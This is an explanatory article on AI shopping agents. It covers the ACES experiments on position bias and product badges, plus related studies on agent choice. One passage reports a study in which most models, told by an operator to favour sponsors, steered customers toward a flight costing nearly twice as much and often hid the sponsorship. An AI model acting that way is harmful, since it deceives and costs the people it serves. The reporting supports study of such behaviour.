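# What AI shopping agents choose: position bias, badges and the ACES experiments

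## The ACES mock shop and its simplest tests

An AI shopping agent is an AI model that chooses a product to buy on a person's behalf. The person types a short request, say for toothpaste, and the agent opens a browser, goes to a shop's website, searches, looks over the results and puts one product in the basket. Several companies released such agents in 2025. OpenAI's Operator and Google's Project Mariner could operate a web browser, and in September OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT.

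Online shops have long steered human customers by choosing which products go at the top of the page, selling advertising places, and attaching labels such as "Overall Pick" to some listings. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods also influence AI models, and in which direction. They built a mock online shop and a shopping agent, together called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), and ran AI models through it thousands of times while changing what was on the page.

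Two of the five authors, Omar Besbes and Yash Kanoria, are professors at Columbia Business School. Akshit Kumar earned his doctorate there and is now at Yale. Amine Allouah and Josué Figueroa work at MyCustomAI, which Columbia Business School describes as specialising in bespoke AI models. Their paper has three versions, from August, October and December 2025. The main results in the first two are for Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google). The December version adds a newer model from each company: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The team's conference poster features these three newer models. Results for one set of models may not hold for the other.

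### One run through the shop

Most earlier test environments for web-using agents, such as WebArena, set a long task on a working website and score whether the agent finishes it. Agents often failed these tasks because of basic problems such as trouble with scrolling. When a run fails before the agent has seen the products, researchers learn little about why it would choose one over another. ACES therefore leaves out the rest of the task and tests only the choice between products. It has no general answer key, since a choice among eight toothpastes, for example, has no correct answer. Instead, the researchers change the page and record how the agent's choices change.

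A run has three steps, which the authors call "Veni, Vidi, Emi" (I came, I saw, I bought). First, a program opens the mock shop, which loads a page with eight products in two rows of four. Each listing has a picture, title, price, average star rating and number of reviews, and some also carry a badge (a label such as "Sponsored"). Second, the program takes a screenshot and sends it to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images as well as text. Third, the model chooses a product by calling a function that adds it to the basket, which ends the run.

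The model receives the screenshot with a default prompt, which casts it as a personal shopping assistant for someone who wants, for example, a good mousepad and has stated no particular requirements. The model must examine the whole screenshot, use its judgment about "what would work well for a typical person," and select one product. It must also explain its criteria and how each product did on them before choosing, and mention any missing or unclear information.

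The shop stocks goods in eight categories: washing machines, office lamps, staplers, mousepads, toothpaste, toilet paper, fitness watches and iPhone 16 Pro covers. These were meant to include cheap and expensive goods, and famous and obscure brands. For each category, the researchers copied eight real listings from Amazon and could then change them one feature at a time.

In the October version, the researchers ran all the 2025 models without explicit reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. GPT-4.1 has no such mode, so turning it off in the others kept the comparison roughly even. The researchers also argue that reasoning models are too slow for an agent with a customer waiting. The default prompt still asks for a written comparison of the products before the purchase, which lets a model do some reasoning before it chooses.

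### The text-only setting

An agent that favours the top row might do so because of the way it reads screenshots. To check, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a "headless" variant with no page or pictures, in which the agent gets a ranked list of eight products as structured data. One entry in their slides for talks on the paper is a KTRIO gaming mousepad at $13.97, with a rating of 4.7, 38,896 reviews, "sponsored" set to true and the other two badges set to false. Such a list is close to what an agent would receive from a shop that offers a data feed for software. Several companies were developing standards for these feeds in 2025.

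The text-only runs reuse the randomised data from the main experiment and differ from it mainly in the interface, to which the authors attribute any difference in behaviour. But the prompts differ too. In the screenshot version, the model explains its choice before buying, whereas in the text-only version it must answer in a fixed format, with the product number first and a brief reason last. Language models write from beginning to end, so a reason that comes after the choice cannot have informed it. The slides also show a different prompt for the text-only setting, which tells the model to consider "any special tags or offers". The estimates beside it match those in the October version, where the printed prompt has no such hint. These discrepancies matter when comparing the strength of badge effects between the two settings.

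### The main experiment

In a real shop, the products at the top of the page are usually there for a reason. They sell well, or have good reviews, or their makers paid for the place. If an agent keeps buying the top product, an observer cannot tell whether the place or the product did the work. The authors break this link by leaving the arrangement to chance. For every category they generated 500 scenarios, which makes 4,000 per model, and in each scenario they:

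- shuffled the eight products over the eight places;
- put "Sponsored" on between one and four listings, "Overall Pick" on one of the remaining listings, and "Only X Remaining", with X between 1 and 5, on one listing that had neither;
- multiplied each price by a random factor, which about two times in three lay between 0.74 and 1.35;
- moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, so that a 4.5 could end up anywhere from 4.1 to 4.9;
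- multiplied each review count by a random factor with a much wider spread, about two times in three between 0.37 and 2.7.

Each product's position and badges are assigned at random, so a good product is no more likely than a bad one to get the top row or a badge. If products in the top row still sell more over thousands of runs, their position is the cause. The researchers kept the changes large enough to affect choices but small enough that a stapler's listing still looked plausible for that stapler.

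To separate the influences, they fit a conditional logit, a statistical model that turns repeated choices among options into a weight for each feature of the options. Every product on the page gets a score, the sum of its features times their weights. For product *j* in run *i*:

$$V_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}} \cdot x_{ij} + \sum_{t} \beta_{t}\, b_{tij} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\, \text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{reviews}} \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j$$

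Here *x* records the row and column, and each *b* is 1 if the listing carries badge *t* and 0 if not. The last term, θ, is the product's own standing appeal, covering whatever the experiment leaves alone, such as the brand and the picture. Price and review count enter as logarithms, so a 10% price difference weighs the same on a washing machine as on a stapler. The model then assumes some random noise on top of each score, which leads to this formula for the chance that the agent picks product *j*:

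$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

A higher score means a larger share of the choices, and a product can lose share because a rival improved.

The weights are hard to interpret by themselves, but they can be converted into changes in a product's chance of selection. If that chance is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Changing a feature multiplies the odds by exp(weight × change in the feature), and the new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. For example, GPT-4.1's weight on ratings is 8.300. If the agent picks a product 10% of the time, the odds are 0.111. An extra 0.1 stars multiplies them by exp(0.83), or 2.29, to give 0.255, which is a probability of 20.3%. The same 0.1 stars would take the product to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain also depends on the starting probability. With GPT-4.1, a product that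 began at 50% would rise to about 70%.

All three models favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed goods, as a sensible shopper would, but to different degrees. Allouah and colleagues express the strength of these preferences as the price increase that would exactly cancel an improvement. An extra 0.1 stars offsets a price increase of 67% for GPT-4.1, 35% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Doubling the number of reviews offsets increases of 37%, 19% and 17% respectively. The same method yields the weights for position and badges, which also differ between models.

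### Tests with one right answer

Before interpreting an agent's preferences, it helps to know whether it can make the choices a careful shopper makes without thinking. To test this, the researchers built pages on which only one choice was correct, and they added four older models: Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In the easiest tests, the agent had an explicit instruction to find the one fitness watch under $25, the one pack of toilet paper under $10, the pink mousepad, the pink stapler, the Otterbox phone cover or the Colgate toothpaste. Most models made no mistakes. The only models that did were versions of Claude Sonnet, mainly on colour. Version 3.5 picked the wrong colour in 13.5% of runs, version 3.7 in 4.4% and version 4 in 3.8%.

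In the harder tests, the agent got the default prompt, with no hint about what to look for, and a page of eight listings that differed only in price or only in rating. In some tests, one listing was 1%, 5% or 10% cheaper than the rest, or rated 0.1 stars higher. In others, all eight prices or ratings varied at random. The agent failed if it chose anything other than the cheapest or best-rated listing.

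| Model | One item 1% cheaper | One item 10% cheaper | Random prices, small spread | One item rated 0.1 higher | Random ratings, 3.0 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 57.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 28.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 17.4% | 71.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 12.6% | 15.1% | 6.0% |
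| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, and models caught large differences more easily than small ones. In their slides, Allouah and colleagues conclude that the newer models "succeed with flying colors". That description fits Gemini 2.5 Flash but is less accurate for Claude Sonnet 4, which missed the better-rated item in 28.7% of runs, about four times as often as the previous version.

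The authors also write that errors fall when all prices vary at random. This holds for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both failed more often with slightly scattered prices than with a single 1% discount. The scattered prices had a standard deviation of only 30 cents, so the two lowest of eight would be about 17 cents apart on average. A buyer would hardly mind such a small difference on a washing machine. A seller might mind more, because a small price cut or a slightly better rating does not guarantee the sale even when nothing else on the page differs.

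The models had to explain their choices, and their explanations for failed tests fell into three kinds. Some treated all eight products as identical, which was common when the discount was 1%. Others noted which product was cheapest or best rated, then chose another without giving a reason. In the third kind, the model recognised the better offer but gave reasons for rejecting it. It wrote that it preferred the "standard" price, that the low price might be a display error, a temporary discount or an outdated listing, or that the difference was too small to matter. According to Columbia Business School, such behaviour may be understandable in ambiguous cases, and a human shopper might also distrust one oddly cheap listing among seven identical ones. These explanations are only a clue to the cause, because a model's account of its choice may not match the process that produced it.

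According to the abstract of the paper's December 2025 version, agents have become better over time at simple tasks with a clear best choice, but strong position effects remain.

The conditional logit predicts the results of these tests poorly. If eight listings are identical except that one has an extra 0.1 stars, GPT-4.1's weights give that listing roughly one chance in four, but GPT-4.1 picked it 84.9% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4 and a 1% discount, the formula gives about 13%, against 99.5% in the test. The likely reason is that the weights come from pages where eight different products differed in everything at once, so a tiny price advantage had little effect. When only one thing differs, it has much more influence on the choice. The weights are a fair summary of choices on ordinary pages with varied products, but the selection rates the formula gives for otherwise identical products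 are extrapolations.

### What the design leaves out

ACES covers one page and one decision. There are no product-detail pages, so the agent sees only what fits in a search result. Allouah and colleagues note in their slides that the agent also does not read customers' reviews, scroll, look at a second page of results or go back and forth between products, and that it states what it wants to buy without clicking on it. An agent that could open listings and read reviews might well depend less on first impressions, but it might also never open a listing in the bottom row. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

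The lack of a specific customer may matter more. The default prompt describes a typical person with no stated preferences, but real buyers usually want something in particular. A September 2025 test partly addressed this with a prompt that called the user price sensitive and told the agent to disregard position. Under the default prompt, a 10% price cut had raised the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product by about 18%. Under the new prompt, it raised them by 165%. A single sentence about the customer can therefore greatly change what an agent buys, and the default results are best read as how an agent chooses when nobody has told it what the customer wants.

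## Where a product appears on the page

All three models in the randomised August 2025 experiment favoured products in the top row. Relative to the bottom row, the top row has a weight of 1.224 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.045 for GPT-4.1 and 0.344 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These weights mean that if the same product appeared in both the top and bottom rows of one column, Claude would pick the top copy 3.4 times as often as the bottom one. GPT-4.1 would pick it 2.8 times as often, and Gemini 1.4 times.

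The models favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first and chose the other three at nearly equal rates. Claude favoured the middle two and chose the first least often. Gemini slightly favoured the two on the right and avoided the second.

Row and column together make a large difference. Suppose Claude sees eight identical products, so that only the place affects the score. The bottom-right corner is the baseline, with a score of 0. The second column of the top row scores 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and the top-left corner 1.224 − 0.297 = 0.927. Raising *e* to these scores gives 1, 5.94 and 2.53, and the total for all eight places is 22.0. Claude would therefore pick a product 4.5% of the time at bottom right, 27.0% in the second column of the top row and 11.5% at top left. The same calculation gives these selection rates for all three models:

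| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

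If position had no effect, every figure would be 12.5%. The figure for the top-left corner, where a reader of English starts, is slightly lower than that for Claude, but the corner is by far the best position for GPT-4.1.

The estimates for single cells are less certain than the overall pattern. The conditional logit has one weight for the row and three for the columns, and it assumes that a column has the same effect in both rows. If only the top-left corner made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose a product, the fitted weights would spread part of that effect over the whole first column, and the 13.1% at bottom left would be too high.

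A product that moved from the bottom row to the top could cost 113% more and still have the same chance of being chosen by Claude. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. For Claude, the move also makes up for a rating a quarter of a star lower.

These values can change quickly. When the researchers repeated the experiment in late September 2025, Claude's and GPT-4.1's position weights had barely changed, but Gemini's weight on the top row had risen from 0.344 to 0.659. This made the top row worth a price increase of about 40%, up from 17%. An earlier update to Gemini had reversed its row preference. The December version of the paper still reports strong position effects, which differ between companies and between versions of a model. On their poster about the newer models, Allouah and colleagues conclude that product ranking "does not apply uniformly". A shop that puts its best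 offers at the top left, as it might for people, would serve some agents better than others.

### The same products as a list

Position also mattered in the text-only setting. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured first place most, and its preference fell almost steadily down the list. A product's odds of being chosen were about 7.5 times as high in first place as in last. With eight identical products, that means a selection rate of about 30% at the top and 4% at the bottom.

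GPT-4.1 also favoured the first place, which multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 2.9, but the odds followed no steady trend after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third place most, which doubled the odds, and none of its other places differed reliably from the last. The evidence for Gemini is weaker because the model was slow, so the researchers ran only 100 scenarios per category instead of 500.

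The text-only results rule out the explanation that position effects are only a side effect of how models read screenshots. Position may still affect a model differently on a page than in a list. A model that simply favoured whatever came first would favour both the top-left corner of a page and the top of a list. GPT-4.1 fits that description, but Claude does not, because it strongly favoured the first item in a list and disfavoured the first column of a page.

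The weights can't be compared directly between the page and the list. Each conditional logit scales its weights to how consistent the agent's choices were, so a more consistent agent gets larger weights for everything. Converting position into price removes this problem. On the page, moving from the bottom-right corner to the model's most favoured position offsets a price increase of about 200% for Claude and 284% for GPT-4.1. In the list, moving from last to the most favoured position offsets an increase of 118% for Claude and 58% for GPT-4.1. Gemini's two figures are close to each other, at 26% on the page and 31% in the list. A data feed therefore seems to weaken position effects for Claude and especially GPT-4.1, although the prompts also differed between the settings.

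### Telling the agent to ignore position

The researchers tried to reduce position bias by adding two sentences to the default prompt. One read "Do not be influenced by the position of the product", and the other told the model to judge only by title, price, ratings, number of reviews and perhaps tags.

The researchers found no statistically significant change in the position weights of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 under the instruction. That fits the results for GPT-4.1, whose top-row weight went from 1.076 to 0.977, but it fits Claude's less well. Claude's column preferences hardly moved, but its top-row weight fell from 1.250 to 1.039, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two estimates do not overlap. The instruction probably had a modest effect on Claude. A place in the top row still offset an 80% price increase for Claude, down from 105%.

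The instruction had a larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its top-row weight dropped from 0.659 to 0.420 and its bias against the first column nearly disappeared, but its bias toward the third column grew. In the text-only setting, the instruction lowered the first-place weight from 1.078 to 0.743 for GPT-4.1, but only from 2.010 to 1.947 for Claude.

Telling the agent that the user was price sensitive, in addition to telling it to ignore position, worked much better. The top row was then worth a price increase of only 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1's preference for the first position in the text-only list disappeared. Position seems to matter most when the model has no other strong reason to prefer one product. The user's price sensitivity gives it such a reason, which the instruction to ignore position does not.

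### Agents that reason for longer

ACES ran the 2025 models without explicit reasoning, so the results might not hold for agents that reason before choosing. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, tested this with 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models at different levels of reasoning effort, and compared the agents' behavior with field data on human shoppers. Their design separates which listings an agent inspects from which of those it then chooses, two steps that ACES merges.

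At the first step, agents inspected lower-ranked listings less often, as people do, though the drop was smaller. They were least likely to inspect those in the middle. This resembles a known weakness called "lost in the middle", in which language models make less use of material halfway through a long input than of material at either end. The ACES lists show no clear sign of it. Claude's preference declined down the list, and Gemini most favoured the third of eight positions. Eight entries may be too few for the effect to appear.

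At the second step, the position effects occurred mostly at lower reasoning effort. Every model that penalised listings in the middle did so less at higher effort. Wadi and Ma conclude that exposure to position bias depends on how the agent is configured, and that what a listing displays may matter more than where it appears.

The 2025 ACES weights describe agents that answer quickly, so it would be a mistake to apply them to an agent that deliberates at length. But many customers may get quick agents, since reasoning takes time and money.

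Agents that reason more can still be steered. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested a different kind of influence by sometimes preselecting one of the options shown to agents that operate a screen. Agents without reasoning took the preselected option about 92% of the time and agents with high reasoning 86%, compared with roughly 50% when nothing was preselected. When the nudge was social approval instead, the agents that reasoned more were slightly more likely to follow it.

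### Choices between two options

The simplest way to test for a position effect is to show a model two options, swap them and see whether the choice changes. *PriceBench* does this with hotel bookings. It gives 29 language models short descriptions of two or three New York hotels at a time and runs every choice in both the original and swapped order. A model unaffected by order should choose the first of two hotels about half the time.

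GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came very close to that. Google's Gemma 3 models took the first hotel 60 to 65% of the time, while Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models took it only around 20% of the time. The benchmark calls five small models position-locked. Llama 3.2 1B took the first hotel every time, regardless of price, and the other four did so 88 to 99.5% of the time.

These models could use at most 16 tokens (word fragments) for their answer, too few to write out a comparison. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed no overall position bias, so a model can avoid it without long written reasoning.

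A model that chooses the first option about 50% of the time can still be swayed by order. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) had models compare pairs of résumés and pairs of colours, and found that they tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. These two tendencies could cancel out, giving an average near 50%. In at least one *PriceBench* task, however, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a three-star hotel at $148 over a four-star one at $281 regardless of order.

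The effect of position also depends on how much other information the agent has. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested listings that differed only in price and measured position bias as the price difference needed to cancel it. That difference was at most 3.2% for models that responded well to price, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which largely ignored price.

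The tasks were very different, which may explain why the 3.2% is so far from the 91% and 113% in ACES. Here, as in the simplest ACES tests, the products differed only in price, so even a small discount gave the model a clear reason to choose. With eight different mousepads on a page, the model has no such clear reason, and position can influence the choice more. Pictures may matter too, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that position bias became "near-deterministic" when the models worked from images.

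In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models picked a software tool for a job from a list of descriptions, and order mattered most when the descriptions gave them no reason to prefer one tool. With two neutral descriptions, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek chose the first tool 80 to 97% of the time. Claude favoured the second, choosing the first only 21% of the time. Many shop searches return nearly interchangeable goods, such as phone covers and toilet paper, and sellers of these goods have the most to gain from a good position.

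The order in which offers arrive can also matter. In 2025, Bansal and colleagues reported that buyers' agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where AI agents act for both buyers and sellers, tended to favour the first offer they received. In such a market, a seller would gain by replying quickly, even with a worse offer. *PriceBench* compares its position-locked models to this "first-proposal bias".

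### Human shoppers

Position also affects people's choices. The best-known evidence on online rankings is Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018), which used data from the travel site Expedia, where some customers had seen hotels in random order. A higher rank made people more likely to click on a hotel but did not affect whether they booked it after clicking. ACES cannot separate the effect on clicks from the effect on purchases, because its agents never open a listing. At the inspection step, where agents and people can be compared, Wadi and Ma found that agents search more extensively than people and that rank has less effect on what they inspect.

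Studies of physical shelves are closer to the ACES layout because shoppers can see the whole display. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) draws on an experiment in which Chandon and colleagues showed 348 shoppers life-size projections of shelves and tracked their eyes. A product's share of choices was 8.8% on the top shelf and 7.9% on the bottom one, a ratio of 1.11, and the difference was not statistically significant. The corresponding ratios between the ACES rows are 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

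People favoured the centre of the shelf, with a share of 9.0% against 7.7% at the sides. Drawing on a second study as well, *Seeing Like a Shopper* puts the human preference for the centre at a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.6. Claude's preference for the middle two columns is in the same direction but stronger, at 1.9. The other two models show no comparable preference.

AI models are not always more sensitive to position than people. In an experiment on choosing songs from a randomly ordered list, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models and a stronger bias in humans. Reading a long list of titles takes effort, so a person may stop early, while a model processes the whole list.

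### When the shop ranks in its own interest

A real shop may put the goods that earn it the most at the top of the page. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in a mock shop that does this, using 20 shopping tasks that each have a best purchase, unlike those in the main ACES experiment. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort three times on each task. The agent made the best purchase in all 60 runs when the shop did not try to steer it, and in 45 of 60 when the shop ranked products in its own favour and changed nothing else.

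The main cause was that the agent stopped searching too early, settling for something good enough near the top and never reaching the better offer further down. This differs from the ACES position effect, where the model sees all eight products and still favors some positions. An agent without that bias could still lose money to a self-serving ranking, because it cannot choose a product it has not looked at.

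## "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and other labels

ACES used three labels that shops put on products: "Sponsored" for paid advertisements, "Overall Pick" for the shop's own endorsement, and "Only X Remaining" for goods about to run out. A program assigned the labels at random, so any difference in how often agents chose the labelled products is due to the label.

No listing carried two badges, so the experiment did not test combinations, such as an advertised product that the shop also endorses. Every page had exactly one "Overall Pick". An endorsement might have less effect in a shop that endorses several products per page.

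The table shows how often an agent in the August 2025 experiment would choose a product with each badge, if it would choose that product 10% of the time without one. The figure in brackets is the price change that would cancel the badge's effect.

| Badge on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% (+92%) | 19.9% (+65%) | 42.6% (+138%) |
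| "Sponsored" | 8.9% (−8%) | 8.0% (−14%) | 7.9% (−11%) |
| "Only X Remaining" | 9.3% (−5%) | 9.1% (−6%) | 7.3% (−14%) |

Gemini's response to "Overall Pick" is the largest. The badge has a weight of 1.897, so it multiplies the odds of selection by exp(1.897), or 6.67. For a product with a 10% selection rate, this raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.741 and the selection rate to 0.741/1.741, or 42.6%. Dividing the badge's weight by the size of the weight on price, 2.190, gives 0.866. Since exp(0.866) is 2.38, the badge is equivalent to a price increase of 138% in the size of its effect.

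At that rate, a $14 mousepad could cost $33 with the badge and Gemini would choose it as often as it did at $14 without the badge. The exact figure is uncertain because the experiment raised the price that much for only about one listing in 500. Comparing the badge with star ratings requires no such extrapolation. The badge helped a product as much as an extra 0.35 stars with Gemini, 0.22 with Claude and 0.10 with GPT-4.1.

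The other two badges had much smaller effects. "Sponsored" reduced the selection rate for all three models, though for Claude the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.8% to almost exactly 10%, so the true effect could be close to nothing. The scarcity label had a statistically significant effect only on Gemini, which chose the product less often. Low-stock warnings are meant to hurry human shoppers into buying, but none of the three models reacted that way.

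The estimate for "Sponsored" covers the label alone, at a fixed position, but Allouah and colleagues point out that a seller who pays for sponsorship also gets a better place. The estimate therefore doesn't show that advertising backfires. Adding the weights for position and label roughly estimates the net effect. Suppose a product with a 10% selection rate in the bottom row moves to the top row and becomes "Sponsored". Its rate rises to 24.8% with Claude and 19.8% with GPT-4.1, so the advertisement still helps considerably. With Gemini it rises only to 10.8%, because the label cancels most of the gain from the better place. By late September, when Gemini favoured the top row more strongly, the same move would have raised the rate to 14.7%. These calculations assume, as the conditional logit does, that the label does equal harm in both rows.

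### The same labels as data

Badges mattered far more in the text-only setting, where the agent gets a ranked list of product data. "Overall Pick" raised a product's selection rate from 10% to 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 58.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 55.6% with GPT-4.1. "Sponsored" cut the same 10% rate to 5.4% for Claude and 1.8% for GPT-4.1. Gemini's fall to 8.9% could be chance, since the researchers ran fewer scenarios with it. The scarcity label, which had made little difference on the page, lowered the rate to 5.4% for Claude, 7.0% for GPT-4.1 and 5.5% for Gemini.

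Expressing the effects as price changes again allows a fairer comparison between the two settings. In the list, "Overall Pick" offset a price increase of 168% for Claude, 178% for GPT-4.1 and 253% for Gemini. All three figures are well above their counterparts on the page, though they lie far outside the range of prices in the experiment. With GPT-4.1, a seller would have had to cut the price by 53% to make up for a "Sponsored" label in the list, compared with 14% on the page. But position affected the choices of Claude and GPT-4.1 less in the list than on the page.

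One likely reason is that a badge is easy to miss in a screenshot. In the list, each badge is a true-or-false field for every product, as prominent as the price. The text-only prompt may also have contributed, since it required the choice before the reason and, in one version, drew attention to tags. If the prompt is not the cause, then when a shop moves from web pages to a data feed, its endorsements would help sellers more and its advertising labels would hurt them more.

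### When the customer cares about price

The September 2025 rerun of the page experiment shows how much the influence of the "Overall Pick" badge depends on what the agent knows about the customer. The researchers tested three prompts. The first was the default, the second told the agent to ignore position, and the third added a sentence about the user's price sensitivity to the second. The table shows how often an agent would choose a product with the badge if it would choose that product 10% of the time without it.

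| Model | Default prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.4% | 18.1% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6% | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6% | 32.8% | 12.9% |

For Claude and GPT-4.1, the badge's advantage disappeared once the agent was told that the user was price sensitive, and neither final figure differs reliably from 10%. Gemini's final figure does, but the badge now offset a price increase of only 4%, compared with about 205% under the default prompt.

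Part of the decline occurred before the prompt included price sensitivity. The instruction to ignore position ended its list of considerations with "and perhaps tags", and the word "perhaps" may have made badges seem less important. Allouah and colleagues report that this instruction did not significantly change Claude's badge weights, but Claude's "Overall Pick" weight fell from 1.009 to 0.686, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. In the text-only setting, the same instruction lowered GPT-4.1's figure from 55.6% to 26.7%. The rest of the decline is due to the sentence "The user is price sensitive", which is the only difference between the last two columns of the table.

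The sentence did not make the agents more tolerant of advertising on the page. With a price-sensitive user, a "Sponsored" label there still lowered a 10% selection rate to just under 8% for all three models. In the list, GPT-4.1 became less averse to the label, but the label still lowered a product's selection rate from 10% to 6.0%.

### Bias or sensible inference

ACES assigned the "Overall Pick" badge at random, so it carried no information about the product, but the agent could not detect this. In a real shop, such a badge might reflect returns, complaints or late deliveries, which don't appear in search results. The default prompt also asks for something that would suit a typical person, and a shop that handles thousands of orders may well have the data to identify it. An agent that follows the badge under that prompt, but ignores it for a customer who mainly wants to save money, is behaving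 much like a sensible human assistant.

The size of the effect is harder to defend. With the same goods and prompt, the same label offset price increases of 65%, 92% and 138% in three different models. The page doesn't show what the endorsement is based on, so it gives no good reason to pay twice the price.

The models also treated the badge differently from other signs of quality. With a price-sensitive user, the weight on ratings fell to between 25% and 55% of its earlier value, depending on the model, while the weight on "Overall Pick" fell to 13% or less. If the models treated the badge simply as further evidence that a product is good, the two weights should have fallen more evenly. But the models may have taken the badge to mean "best for most people", which is of little use once the customer has a particular preference. The experiment can't settle this, because the agents weren't told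 how the shop awards its badges. A direct test would be to tell them in the prompt that the shop sells the badge, or bases it on return rates.

Badges can also noticeably change how often people click on products and add them to the basket, as Markus Lill and three co-authors found in *Product Badges and Consumer Choice on Digital Platforms* (2024). Allouah and colleagues compare their result with this finding, but only on the direction of the effect. The two studies have different designs, and ACES had no human participants, so nobody has shown whether agents trust an "Overall Pick" more than people do.

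Human shoppers also seem to rely on such cues most when they don't know what they want. Shulman's Brown University thesis describes experiments by Venema and colleagues (2020) on social proof, meaning signs of what other people have chosen. Participants picked colours or shopped for food, and the cues most influenced those without a strong preference. Social proof is not quite the same as a shop's endorsement, but the pattern resembles what happened when the ACES prompt began to describe the customer. The practical remedy in both cases is to decide beforehand what matters.

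### Sponsorship in the agent's own instructions

In ACES, some listings are labelled "Sponsored", but the agent gets no instructions about the label. When a shop or booking site runs the assistant, however, it may earn money from what the assistant recommends. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models as booking assistants on a flight site. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, included a request to favour airlines that sponsored the site. Each model then had to recommend one of two comparable flights, with the sponsor's costing almost twice as much. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time.

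This is compatible with the ACES result, because the flight study measures whether a model favours the operator or the customer when their interests conflict, whereas ACES measures how a model responds to a label when it has no reason to favour the advertiser. Claude Sonnet 4 chose sponsored listings slightly less often in ACES, but it promoted them in a second flight experiment, where the customer had already asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Without reasoning, it brought up the sponsored alternative at least 99% of the time. When it did, it described that flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted in 82 to 93% of cases, depending on how well off the customer seemed.

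The customer may not learn that the recommendation is an advertisement. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They did not misstate prices, durations or stopovers.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. For customers who seemed well off, it increased recommendations of the more expensive flight by about 17.5 percentage points. For customers who seemed poor, it reduced them by an estimated 9 points, but the margin of error was larger than that. Telling models to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations from many of them. It often had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which then recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking recommended the sponsored flight much less often, whichever side it was told to favour.

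A request from the customer can work better. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, that rate fell to 1.0%, and for the OpenAI models it fell from 53.0% to zero. The table puts both prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight hard to justify. The price-sensitive prompt in ACES was also a short sentence from the customer's side that outweighed a commercial cue.

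The replication also shows how easily such percentages can change. Another AI model reads each reply and judges which flight it recommends. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, that judge had too little room to finish its reasoning, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they expected. GPT-4o's final rate, 45%, was also well below what the original study implied, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies.

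### Claims that nobody has checked

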